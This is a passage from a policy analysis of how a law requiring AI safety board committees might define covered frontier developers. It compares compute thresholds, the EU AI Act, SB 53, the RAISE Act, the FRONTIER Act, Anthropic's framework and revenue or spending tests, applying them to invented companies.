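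Reed's bill would not require OpenAI to have an independent audit committee, because the audit committee rule applies only to listed issuers and the bill did not mention listings or board committees. A safety committee law limited to listed issuers would miss OpenAI too. If that law applied to all issuers instead, Reed's bill would extend it to large private developers, and they could not avoid it by staying private.

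Registration could still come late. Suppose a developer's valuation first passes $700 million in January 2027 and its financial year ends in December. The bill's 18-month registration period would start at the end of that December, so the deadline would fall in mid-2029, two and a half years after the company crossed the threshold. Investors could probably tolerate that delay, but an AI developer could train and release several generations of models in that time.

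The bill was meant mainly to inform investors and the public, and its valuation test shows why that differs from preventing harm. A $30 billion AI developer whose founders own 98% of the shares would fall below the threshold, because outsiders would hold only $600 million. The company might also have far fewer than 5,000 employees. Exempting it makes sense if the aim is to protect outside investors, because there are few of them, but who owns the shares doesn't affect how dangerous the company's models are.

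The test based on revenue and employees comes closer to what Langevoort and Thompson mean by a societal footprint, since it ignores who owns the shares. Reed looked beyond investors too, arguing in the Congressional Record (2022) that the public needed more insight into large private companies. He quoted a warning that the lack of information affected policymakers and could affect the wider economy. The Consumer Federation of America, which supported the bill, complained of less accountability for corporate wrongdoing as well as less information for investors. But the remedy in each case was disclosure, which would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model that it had described accurately in its annual report.

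The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants the SEC to count a company's shareholders by the true owners of its shares instead of the holders of record. Langevoort and Thompson also considered the current count archaic, but they preferred a test based on how much a company's shares trade. Georgiev thought that counting true owners would bring a number of large private companies into the public system, but that the change might be too blunt to be feasible. Counting true owners would have little effect on an AI laboratory owned by one wealthy founder.

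Georgiev also considered moving some duties out of securities law, so that they would no longer depend on whether a company is public or private. He expected this to be difficult and costly for existing disclosure and governance rules, and he thought reform of securities law might have to wait for the next market crisis. A safety committee requirement would be new, so Congress could put it in a separate AI law from the start and apply it to every frontier developer, listed or private.

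## Defining covered developers by training compute

A separate AI law would need its own way to identify frontier developers. Most lawmakers have started with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOPS, by contrast, means operations per second and measures a chip's speed.

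Compute appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training a model, and using it as a threshold doesn't require agreement on what makes a model dangerous. It also roughly tracks training cost, so a high threshold leaves out university groups and most start-ups. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, although the relationship is loose.

LawAI, a legal research institute, told a California working group that compute thresholds are an excellent initial filter, best combined with other tools such as capability tests. It suggested judging any definition by how clear it is and how well it tracks risk, resists circumvention and adapts to change. Compute thresholds do well on clarity but less well on the other three criteria.

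### Estimating the figure

The standard estimate needs two numbers. One is the model's parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The other is the quantity of training data in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. So:

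Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the estimate counts only these "active" parameters. For example, training a hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Training one with 1 trillion active parameters on the same number of tokens takes five times as many, or 1.2 × 10^26.

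| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Time on 50,000 chips | About 14 days | About 69 days |
| Cost of renting the chips | About $33 million | About $167 million |
| Above the EU's 10^25 line? | Yes | Yes |
| Above the US 10^26 line? | No | Yes |

The times and costs assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. They leave out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of data, which can easily exceed the cost of the final run.

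A regulator could use the same assumptions to check a developer's figure. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run gives a second estimate that does not depend on what the developer says about its model. A company that reported 5 × 10^25 operations after running 50,000 such chips for ten weeks would need to explain why its figure differed from that estimate.

The advance notice is especially useful for a board mandate because a safety committee must exist before it can approve a release. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. The larger model's developer would therefore come under the Act at the start of the model's ten-week training run, and would have known months earlier that it would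 be covered.

### The European and American lines

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The Act classes such a model as posing systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the compute threshold or of learning that it will.

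With that notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. The developer of the smaller model might argue this if the model handled dozens of languages but was poor at science and programming. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands.

The Commission can also add a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors including the model's size, training data, capability test results and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation. Compute therefore decides most cases under the Act, but officials can make exceptions for models above or below the threshold.

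The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. It comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report models trained with more computing power than that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states had already borrowed the number. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both use it, as does the FRONTIER Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules, concludes that the EU's regime covers more models than any current state law. The American laws generally add a financial test, so that their heavier duties fall only on large developers.

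The FRONTIER Act counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid coverage by training with integer arithmetic. The printed bill gives the threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations, but the drafters plainly meant 10^26.

### Counting later training, and other companies' models

After a model's main training run, developers usually fine-tune it before release by training it further on a smaller set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Under the FRONTIER Act, the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. If the smaller model's developer used another 8 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, its total would rise to 1.04 × 10^26, and the company would become a frontier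 developer without starting a new model.

A developer that keeps improving one model must therefore keep a running total of its training compute. The simple formula is less reliable for reinforcement learning, because the model may generate thousands of attempts that training then discards. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, not the six the formula assumes, so the developer has to count the attempts separately. The Act does not specify whether all of these attempts count toward the total, though its wording is probably broad enough to include them.

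A harder problem arises when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a start-up downloads the larger model, which its developer has published, and fine-tunes it for legal work using 10^22 operations. Training the finished model took more than 10^26 operations in total, nearly all of them by the original developer. The FRONTIER Act covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model. One could read this to include the start-up, since the total covers the original run as well as what "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The more natural reading excludes the start-up, because it did only a tiny part of the training. The bill's main duties apply only above a financial threshold, so a small start-up would escape them on either reading, but a large bank or software company that fine-tuned the same model might not.

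Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the larger model, a third is 4 × 10^25 operations, thousands of times what the legal start-up used. The final version of California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a similar threshold for fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25 operations. A safety committee law would need a rule like these, because without one it might require independent directors at hundreds of firms that had only adapted a published model.

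### Hard cases

Distillation is the best-known way to produce a capable model with little compute. A large "teacher" model produces text or other outputs, and the developer trains a smaller "student" to imitate them. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.8 × 10^24 operations, far below either threshold, yet the student may acquire much of the teacher's ability.

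The answer changes if the law also counts the compute used to generate the training text. If the larger model writes all 10 trillion tokens, that takes about 2 × 10^25 operations. The preamble to the EU's Act includes synthetic data generation in the total, which would bring this student model to roughly 2.2 × 10^25, over the European threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention synthetic data. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 directly covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost enough.

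Distillation matters less for a board mandate than for a rule about individual models. A developer that distils its own frontier model is already covered because it trained that model, and its committee could have authority over the distilled model too. The mandate could miss companies that distil somebody else's model, with or without permission. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers monitor for unauthorised distillation and report it to the government. That may reduce the problem, but it would not bring the company doing the copying under the law.

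A system can also gain ability from heavy computation at the time of use, which no training threshold counts. The smaller model needs about 4 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it works through a problem for a million tokens before answering, it needs a thousand times as many, and it may solve problems it otherwise could not. A company could also run many copies of the model together and have them check one another's work. Neither method changes the model's training compute of 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A cumulative total captures part of this gain because it includes the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, but the total does not increase when a customer or rival builds a better system around an existing model.

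A more general difficulty is that better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated, from models published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, an ability that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would take 6 × 10^25 in eight months, which is below the American threshold. It would fall below the European one in under two and a half years. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its framework and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

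In an early version of SB 1047, California's legislators tried to hold the capability standard fixed as the compute needed to meet it fell. As *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains, the bill would also have covered a model trained with less than 10^26 operations if its developer could expect it to perform as well as a model above that threshold could in 2024. But developers would have had to predict their models' performance, which is not as simple as counting operations.

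The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that amendments to SB 53, made in response to opponents, had excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. Under the final law, a state department reviews the definitions each year and recommends changes, which the legislature need not adopt.

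Finally, a company could deliberately train just under the threshold, as some small public companies kept their float below $75 million. The larger model's developer could cut its training data from 20 trillion tokens to 16.5 trillion, which would bring the total to 9.9 × 10^25 operations and probably make the model only slightly worse. But later training also counts, so the company would have only 10^24 operations left for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is very little for a model of that size. It would have to cut the main run further or release an unfinished product.

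Only some developers would be tempted to avoid coverage this way. EconoTimes put the leading models of late 2026 at roughly 10^27 operations, so a company that stayed under 10^26 would be training with about a tenth of its leading rivals' compute. OpenAI could not do that and remain a leader, but a company whose models were about a year behind might well find it worthwhile. It would have to start before training its first frontier model, because the FRONTIER Act's definition covers any entity that has ever trained one.

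### How many models each line captures

The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by mid-2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. They expected each year to add more models than the last, because chips get cheaper and companies spend more while the threshold stays fixed.

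The number of companies above a compute threshold should grow more slowly than the number of models, since one developer may train several large models a year. Even so, a threshold that covered only the leading developers when lawmakers chose it will gradually cover companies well behind them.

Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold, set at one tenth of the largest training run to date. It would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. With the largest runs at about 10^27, the threshold would now be 10^26, the same as in current American law. But a developer could fall outside the law because a competitor had completed a larger training run, even though its own model had become no safer. If the law is meant to prevent catastrophes, that seems a poor reason to release a company from having a safety committee.

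### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

The lower threshold came into dispute in October 2026, after Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. 24/7 Wall St. reproduced his post in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

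Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the proposed threshold is about one-hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models. Sacks argued that compliance would give well-funded laboratories an advantage because they could absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

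Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that trained models using more than 10^25 operations and either had more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described Anthropic's draft bill as a translation of the framework into legislative language. Anthropic had earlier praised SB 53 for focusing on large companies and exempting start-ups.

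With both conditions in place, the mandate would not cover a start-up that trained the smaller model but earned $80 million and spent $300 million on research. This addresses most of Sacks's objection about small firms. His general point about costs is sound, since complying with Sarbanes-Oxley also took a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. But a company that spends a billion dollars a year on AI research can afford a few independent directors.

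His word "eventually" has more force. As training gets cheaper, nearly any company that builds its own general-purpose models will pass 10^25, and the financial test will almost entirely determine who is covered. The compute threshold would then mainly exclude companies that spend heavily on AI without training large general models, such as a maker of self-driving cars. The same will happen to the 10^26 threshold a few years later. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already proposed basing the trigger on characteristics of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or compute, instead of characteristics of the model.

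### A threshold the regulator can raise but not lower

Legislators can let an agency change a threshold that becomes outdated. Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise but not lower the Act's compute and financial thresholds. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would affect only later obligations.

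The section's goal is to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest. When setting a threshold, the Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, the cost of training, inflation and the effect on the companies concerned.

This goal may conflict with the Under Secretary's inability to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware brings more companies over a fixed threshold, including some whose models are now ordinary, and raising the threshold exempts them again. Better algorithms make models below the threshold more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. If tests showed in 2028 that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone build a biological weapon, the Act's criteria would support a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary could not set one. Congress would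 have to amend the law.

An agency that could lower the compute threshold could extend its authority to thousands of companies without a vote in Congress, which is one reason to let it only raise the threshold. Another is that a developer planning a long training run would like to know that it will not fall under new rules halfway through. An opponent such as Sacks would also presumably find a bill easier to accept if its reach could only shrink. But Congress could address these concerns in other ways, such as requiring long notice and published evidence before any reduction. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the coverage criteria every year, without limiting the review to increases, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold as technology changes.

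The restriction matters more because the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could not fill the gap by regulating models below the federal threshold. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's draft for overriding state laws while leaving Congress as the only source of stronger rules. Hashim thought the FRONTIER Act was the better bill overall, but it too would leave Congress as the only body able to lower its thresholds.

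Even raising the compute threshold would need some care in a board mandate. If it rose from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, a developer whose largest model fell between the two would no longer be covered, and its board could abolish the safety committee while the company was still selling that model. A law could prevent this by keeping the requirement in force for as long as the company offers a model that exceeded an earlier threshold.

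### Defining models by what they can do

The Secure AI Act, which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, unveiled in July 2026, defines covered models by capability rather than training compute. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill covers a model, or a system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write the tests and revise them periodically. Developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release but would not need its approval.

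This definition handles most of the hard cases better. It covers a distilled model that can plan a cyberattack, however little compute was used to train it, and a system that becomes dangerous only when several models work together. Gains in training efficiency do not weaken the test, because it measures what a model can do. The words "could be modified" also cover a model that behaves safely on release but loses its safeguards after a little fine-tuning.

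The main drawback is that a developer can calculate its compute before training but cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until the model exists. Test results may also depend on how hard the testers try, since a model that fails at a task with simple instructions may succeed with better tools and more time. A developer that would rather avoid coverage has little reason to try hard. Mistakes could be expensive, because the bill provides for fines of at least $100,000 a day for failing to give the required access. The law firm King & Spalding advises developers near the threshold to prepare to document how they decided whether a model was covered, and warns that the board's tests could change.

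This uncertainty is manageable under Warner's bill because the duty arises late, 21 days before release, when the developer has a model it can test. But a company cannot recruit independent directors, explain the technology to them and give them staff in three weeks. If a capability test were the only trigger for a safety committee, many developers would learn that they needed one just as they wanted to release the model.

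Drafters can instead combine compute and capability measures, as LawAI recommended. A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, defined its lowest tier as systems without capabilities likely to pose major security risks. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, the bill would initially have relied on compute as a proxy for capability, placing any system whose final training run used less than 10^24 operations in that tier.

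A safety committee law could do the same with a higher compute threshold. Developers would have to form a committee before starting a training run above 10^26 operations, when they can plan for it. The law would also cover a developer below that threshold if its model produced a dangerous result on a government test, and it could bar the developer from releasing the model until it formed a committee. The delay might cost a small company a great deal, so the law would have to specify who runs the test and how the company can challenge the result.

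## Defining covered developers by revenue and spending

Training compute describes a model rather than the company that a board mandate binds. Several laws and proposals outside AI impose board rules based on a company's size and treat listed and unlisted companies alike.

### Board mandates triggered by size

Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In a company with more than 500 employees in Germany, employee representatives must hold a third of the seats on the supervisory board. Above 2,000 employees, they must hold half, although the shareholders can in practice choose the chair, who has a casting vote. These rules apply whether or not the company is listed on a stock exchange. Robert Bosch GmbH, the engineering group, has never listed its shares, and employee representatives hold half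 the seats on its supervisory board.

Most private German companies are GmbHs, limited companies that normally need no supervisory board. A GmbH that grows past 500 employees must create one. A safety committee law would have a similar effect on an AI laboratory whose board consists of its founders, because it would first have to recruit independent directors.

Companies avoid the German rules mainly through their choice of legal form. The statutes cover only specified forms, which exclude companies incorporated abroad and many partnerships. A German business can also become a Societas Europaea (SE), a type of company under EU law. Management and employees then negotiate over board seats, and if they fail to agree, the company generally keeps its previous arrangement. A business that converts with 450 employees and no employee representatives on its board can usually grow to 10,000 employees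 without having to add representatives.

American AI laws are harder to escape in this way. The bill that gave New York's RAISE Act its present form applied the Act to any "person", including partnerships, business trusts, limited liability companies and any other nongovernmental organisation (New York State Assembly, 2026). A board mandate this broad would also have to specify who forms the committee when a developer has no board, as the audit committee rule does for listed partnerships.

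A headcount threshold suits a law about employee representation, but it would work poorly for a law about frontier AI developers, because a laboratory with 300 staff can train a frontier model.

California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004 uses revenue instead, and it extended the audit committee requirement beyond listed companies two years after Sarbanes-Oxley. A charity with gross revenue of $2 million or more in a financial year must have its accounts audited and, if it is a corporation, must have an audit committee. The committee may not include the charity's staff, chief executive or treasurer, and fewer than half of its members may come from the charity's finance committee. Charities have no shareholders and cannot list, so the state attorney general enforces the rule.

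The charity law excludes government grants and contracts from revenue if the government already requires the charity to account for how it spent the money. A charity with $3 million of revenue, half of it from such a contract, therefore counts as having $1.5 million and needs no committee. The rule probably covers the OpenAI Foundation in any year when its own revenue is high enough, but not the company it controls.

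Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a revenue test in her Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018. It would have covered American companies with more than $1 billion in gross receipts in a tax year, and their employees would have elected at least 40% of the directors. The test would have covered unlisted companies such as Cargill, a family-controlled food company with revenue of more than $100 billion a year, as well as listed ones such as Walmart. Congress never passed the bill, so there is no evidence of how companies would have responded.

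These examples show that a board mandate doesn't need a stock exchange to define which organisations it covers or to enforce it. But California's charity law and Warren's bill both use revenue as the test, and an AI laboratory may have no revenue for years while spending billions.

### The financial tests in AI laws and bills

Most American AI laws and bills place a few duties on every "frontier developer", meaning any company that has started training a model above the 10^26 threshold, and heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", which must also pass a financial test. The tests below all count affiliates' revenue and spending, with two possible exceptions: the published summaries of the Great American AI Act and Anthropic's framework do not mention affiliates.

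- SB 53, the California law whose definitions Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces, requires gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.
- New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has the same $500 million test and takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, uses the $500 million test too.
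- The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, sets the same figure for large developers, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.
- The FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, requires gross revenue of more than $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" developer has revenue of more than $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period.
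- Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines its lower compute threshold of 10^25 with either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

New York's original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the earlier definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. New York also exempts its accredited universities to the extent that they are doing academic research.

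The Great American AI Act would have added a financial test even for the lighter duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a company would have needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to be a frontier developer, which no state law requires. In July the draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, turned one part of it into the FRONTIER Act, as Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. In the new bill, compute alone makes a company a frontier developer, and the $50 million threshold is used instead in the test for a large frontier developer. The bill was still in U.S. House committees in September.

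The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds are three-year totals, so a developer can meet them with lower annual figures. A developer that averages $17 million a year in revenue and $334 million a year in AI spending counts as "large". The "very large" class starts at annual averages of about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in AI spending. Anthropic's framework instead applies its $1 billion spending figure to a single year.

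The Act counts money paid or incurred for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company's accounts treat it. Suppose a developer buys $1.5 billion of chips for training and spreads the cost over five years in its accounts. Its reported expense would be $300 million a year, but the Act would count the full $1.5 billion at once. The definition has no rule for dividing the cost of chips used for both training and serving customers, so a developer close to the threshold could attribute more of the cost to serving customers.

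### What they require of internal governance

None of these laws and proposals requires a board committee. California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure it carries out the framework (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). A developer could comply by writing that its chief executive decides on every release after hearing from the safety team. New York and Illinois use the same words about governance.

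Of SB 53's provisions, the whistleblower rules involve the board most directly. A large developer must let employees who work on safety report concerns anonymously. It must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but SB 53 does not require the directors to act on them.

The laws can still give some force to a committee that a company sets up voluntarily. A large developer must follow its own published framework, and New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the framework requires a board committee to review each major release, the developer breaks the law by skipping the review. But the developer can remove the committee from the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

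Illinois goes further by requiring an independent party to audit large developers' compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as the first state law to do this. The version the state senate passed requires the audits from 2028. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated senior staff to carry out the framework and given them enough power. An auditor might criticise a company whose safety chief could not delay a release, but the Act does not require that person to be independent of management.

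The FRONTIER Act requires a similar annual audit for large developers. Very large developers must also hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether their governance and safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months. That organisation could recommend a board committee, but the Act does not require one. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. The Act therefore relies on outside assessors and a government official for much of what a safety committee would do inside the company.

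Anthropic's framework would require each developer to name the corporate officer mainly responsible for its safety framework and to certify its compliance every year. Because an officer is part of management, this is closer to the Sarbanes-Oxley rule that executives certify the accounts than to the rule on audit committees.

A safety committee law could take its definition of a covered developer from any of these texts. But lawmakers chose those definitions for duties such as publishing documents and hiring auditors, which a company can start doing much faster than it can change its board.

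### The case for regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for a financial trigger. They propose that the law cover a company based on its characteristics, such as its spending, regardless of which models it has trained. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one.

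They argue in part that training compute is becoming a poor guide to ability, because models also gain from computation at the time of use. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, yet it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. It also gets harder to tell which models are covered as methods change. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, lawmakers have to decide whether the new model is covered too.

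Their more important argument for a board mandate is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from a foreign government, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or secretly abolish an internal body meant to guard against such failures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. One might be a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make pathogens, and the other a much weaker model that has it. A committee with authority only over models above a compute threshold could not oversee the weaker model, while a committee responsible for the whole company could consider the combination.

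Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug takes years to develop and does not normally become riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. AI developers are more like banks because they constantly update their models and the systems around them.

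Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers routinely adjust models after release, and a committee could not usefully vote on every change. The paper suggests that developers report at regular intervals and whenever they make a major decision likely to increase capability substantially or add a substantial risk of severe harm. A safety committee law could use a similar test to determine which decisions need the committee's approval. Someone would still have to judge what is substantial, and management should probably not do so alone.

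These arguments support company-wide duties more strongly than a purely financial trigger. The paper accepts that a law could use a model to decide which companies it covers, and then regulate everything those companies do. The state laws already do some of this through their rules on governance and internal use, which concern the company's conduct more generally. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a law a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the drawbacks of counting compute.

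### Objections to a financial trigger

A developer might divide its spending among several companies so that none of them reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already combine related companies in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. They add that avoidance would be easy to spot because so few companies develop frontier AI. Their sample clause does not mention affiliates, so it would depend on those doctrines. The state laws address the problem more directly by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. New York also treats a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person, which could cover separate companies that finance a model together.

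The authors are more concerned that a spending threshold would miss dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. If many such companies could build models capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, regulating the biggest spenders would not be enough. They argue it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would carry risks of their own. They admit they have no very good answer for the other companies. They suggest using advanced AI to strengthen defences, and they consider controlling the use and possession of powerful models, though such controls would threaten personal liberty.

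The findings of a bill in the Illinois General Assembly also conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

Spending is also hard to compare across companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts advising the state, warns against using training compute alone but concludes that it may be the best measure of cost because the alternatives are difficult to calibrate across developers. For example, DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million for its V3 model covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research. A company with cheaper staff or more efficient methods can also build a similar model for less money, so a spending test would favour it even if its model were equally dangerous.

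The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz prefers revenue to both compute and training cost. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, the firm argues that a test based on development cost cannot separate start-ups from large companies, because both are trying to build successful models, and that revenue better identifies companies that can bear heavier regulation. This is reasonable for costs such as legal advice and paperwork, but it assumes that a company with little revenue has little money. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by mid-2025 without selling a product. A revenue test would exempt companies like this, and Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in such a test because it has invested in Safe Superintelligence.

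A law could instead define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. This definition tracks the relevant capabilities more closely than revenue or spending does, but it has the same weakness as a moving compute threshold, because a developer's status would depend partly on its rivals. The paper notes that thresholds for compute, revenue and expenditure are more common in regulation, and that each involves trade-offs.

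### The definitions applied to invented companies

The table applies these definitions to four invented companies, one of them both before and after a buyout. Their figures have stayed the same for three years:

- a private laboratory with 300 staff and no revenue, which spends $2 billion a year on AI and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations;
- a listed conglomerate with 100,000 staff and revenue of $80 billion a year, whose small AI laboratory spends $250 million a year, earns $40 million and has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations;
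- a private mid-sized company with 1,500 staff and revenue of $700 million a year, all from AI, which spends $400 million a year on AI and whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations; and
- a listed developer with 6,000 staff and revenue of $20 billion a year, which spends $15 billion a year on AI and has trained a model with 10^27 operations.

| Definition | Laboratory with no revenue | Conglomerate | Mid-sized company | Listed developer | Same developer after going private |
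|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley audit committee rule | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| German board seats for employees, if all staff work in Germany | None | Half | A third | Half | Half |
| Accountable Capitalism Act | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, and Illinois Act | Lighter duties | Full duties | No | Full duties | Full duties |
| RAISE Act before the amendment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
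| Great American AI Act draft | No | Full duties | No | Full duties | Full duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | No | Very large | Very large |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A listed developer that goes private is no longer subject to the audit committee rule, but it still falls under any AI definition that covered it before, because the buyout does not change its revenue, spending or models. A safety committee law that used any of these financial tests would therefore remove the main legal advantage of going private.

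Of the AI definitions, only Anthropic's framework covers the mid-sized company, because every other compute threshold in the table is 10^26 and the company spends less than $1 billion. Whether that is a gap depends on how dangerous a model of that size is. Omitting the laboratory without revenue is more serious, because the state laws put the heavier duties on the conglomerate even though the laboratory spends eight times as much on AI and has trained a larger model.

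### "And" and "or"

The laboratory escapes most of the duties because its revenue is too low. SB 53 requires a developer to meet thresholds for both compute and revenue. The FRONTIER Act requires it to meet thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, so a developer can spend $6 billion in three years and still not count as large if its revenue is too low. Anthropic's framework requires a developer to meet the compute threshold and either the revenue or the spending threshold, so it covers the laboratory.

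The lighter duties may require very little of a laboratory of this kind. Under the state laws, every frontier developer must report serious safety incidents and publish a short report when it deploys a new model. But "deploy" means making the model available for use by someone outside the company, so a laboratory that uses its models only internally, perhaps to automate its own research, never has to publish that report. Only large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The revenue test therefore exempts a company without customers from the reports that regulators would learn the most from.

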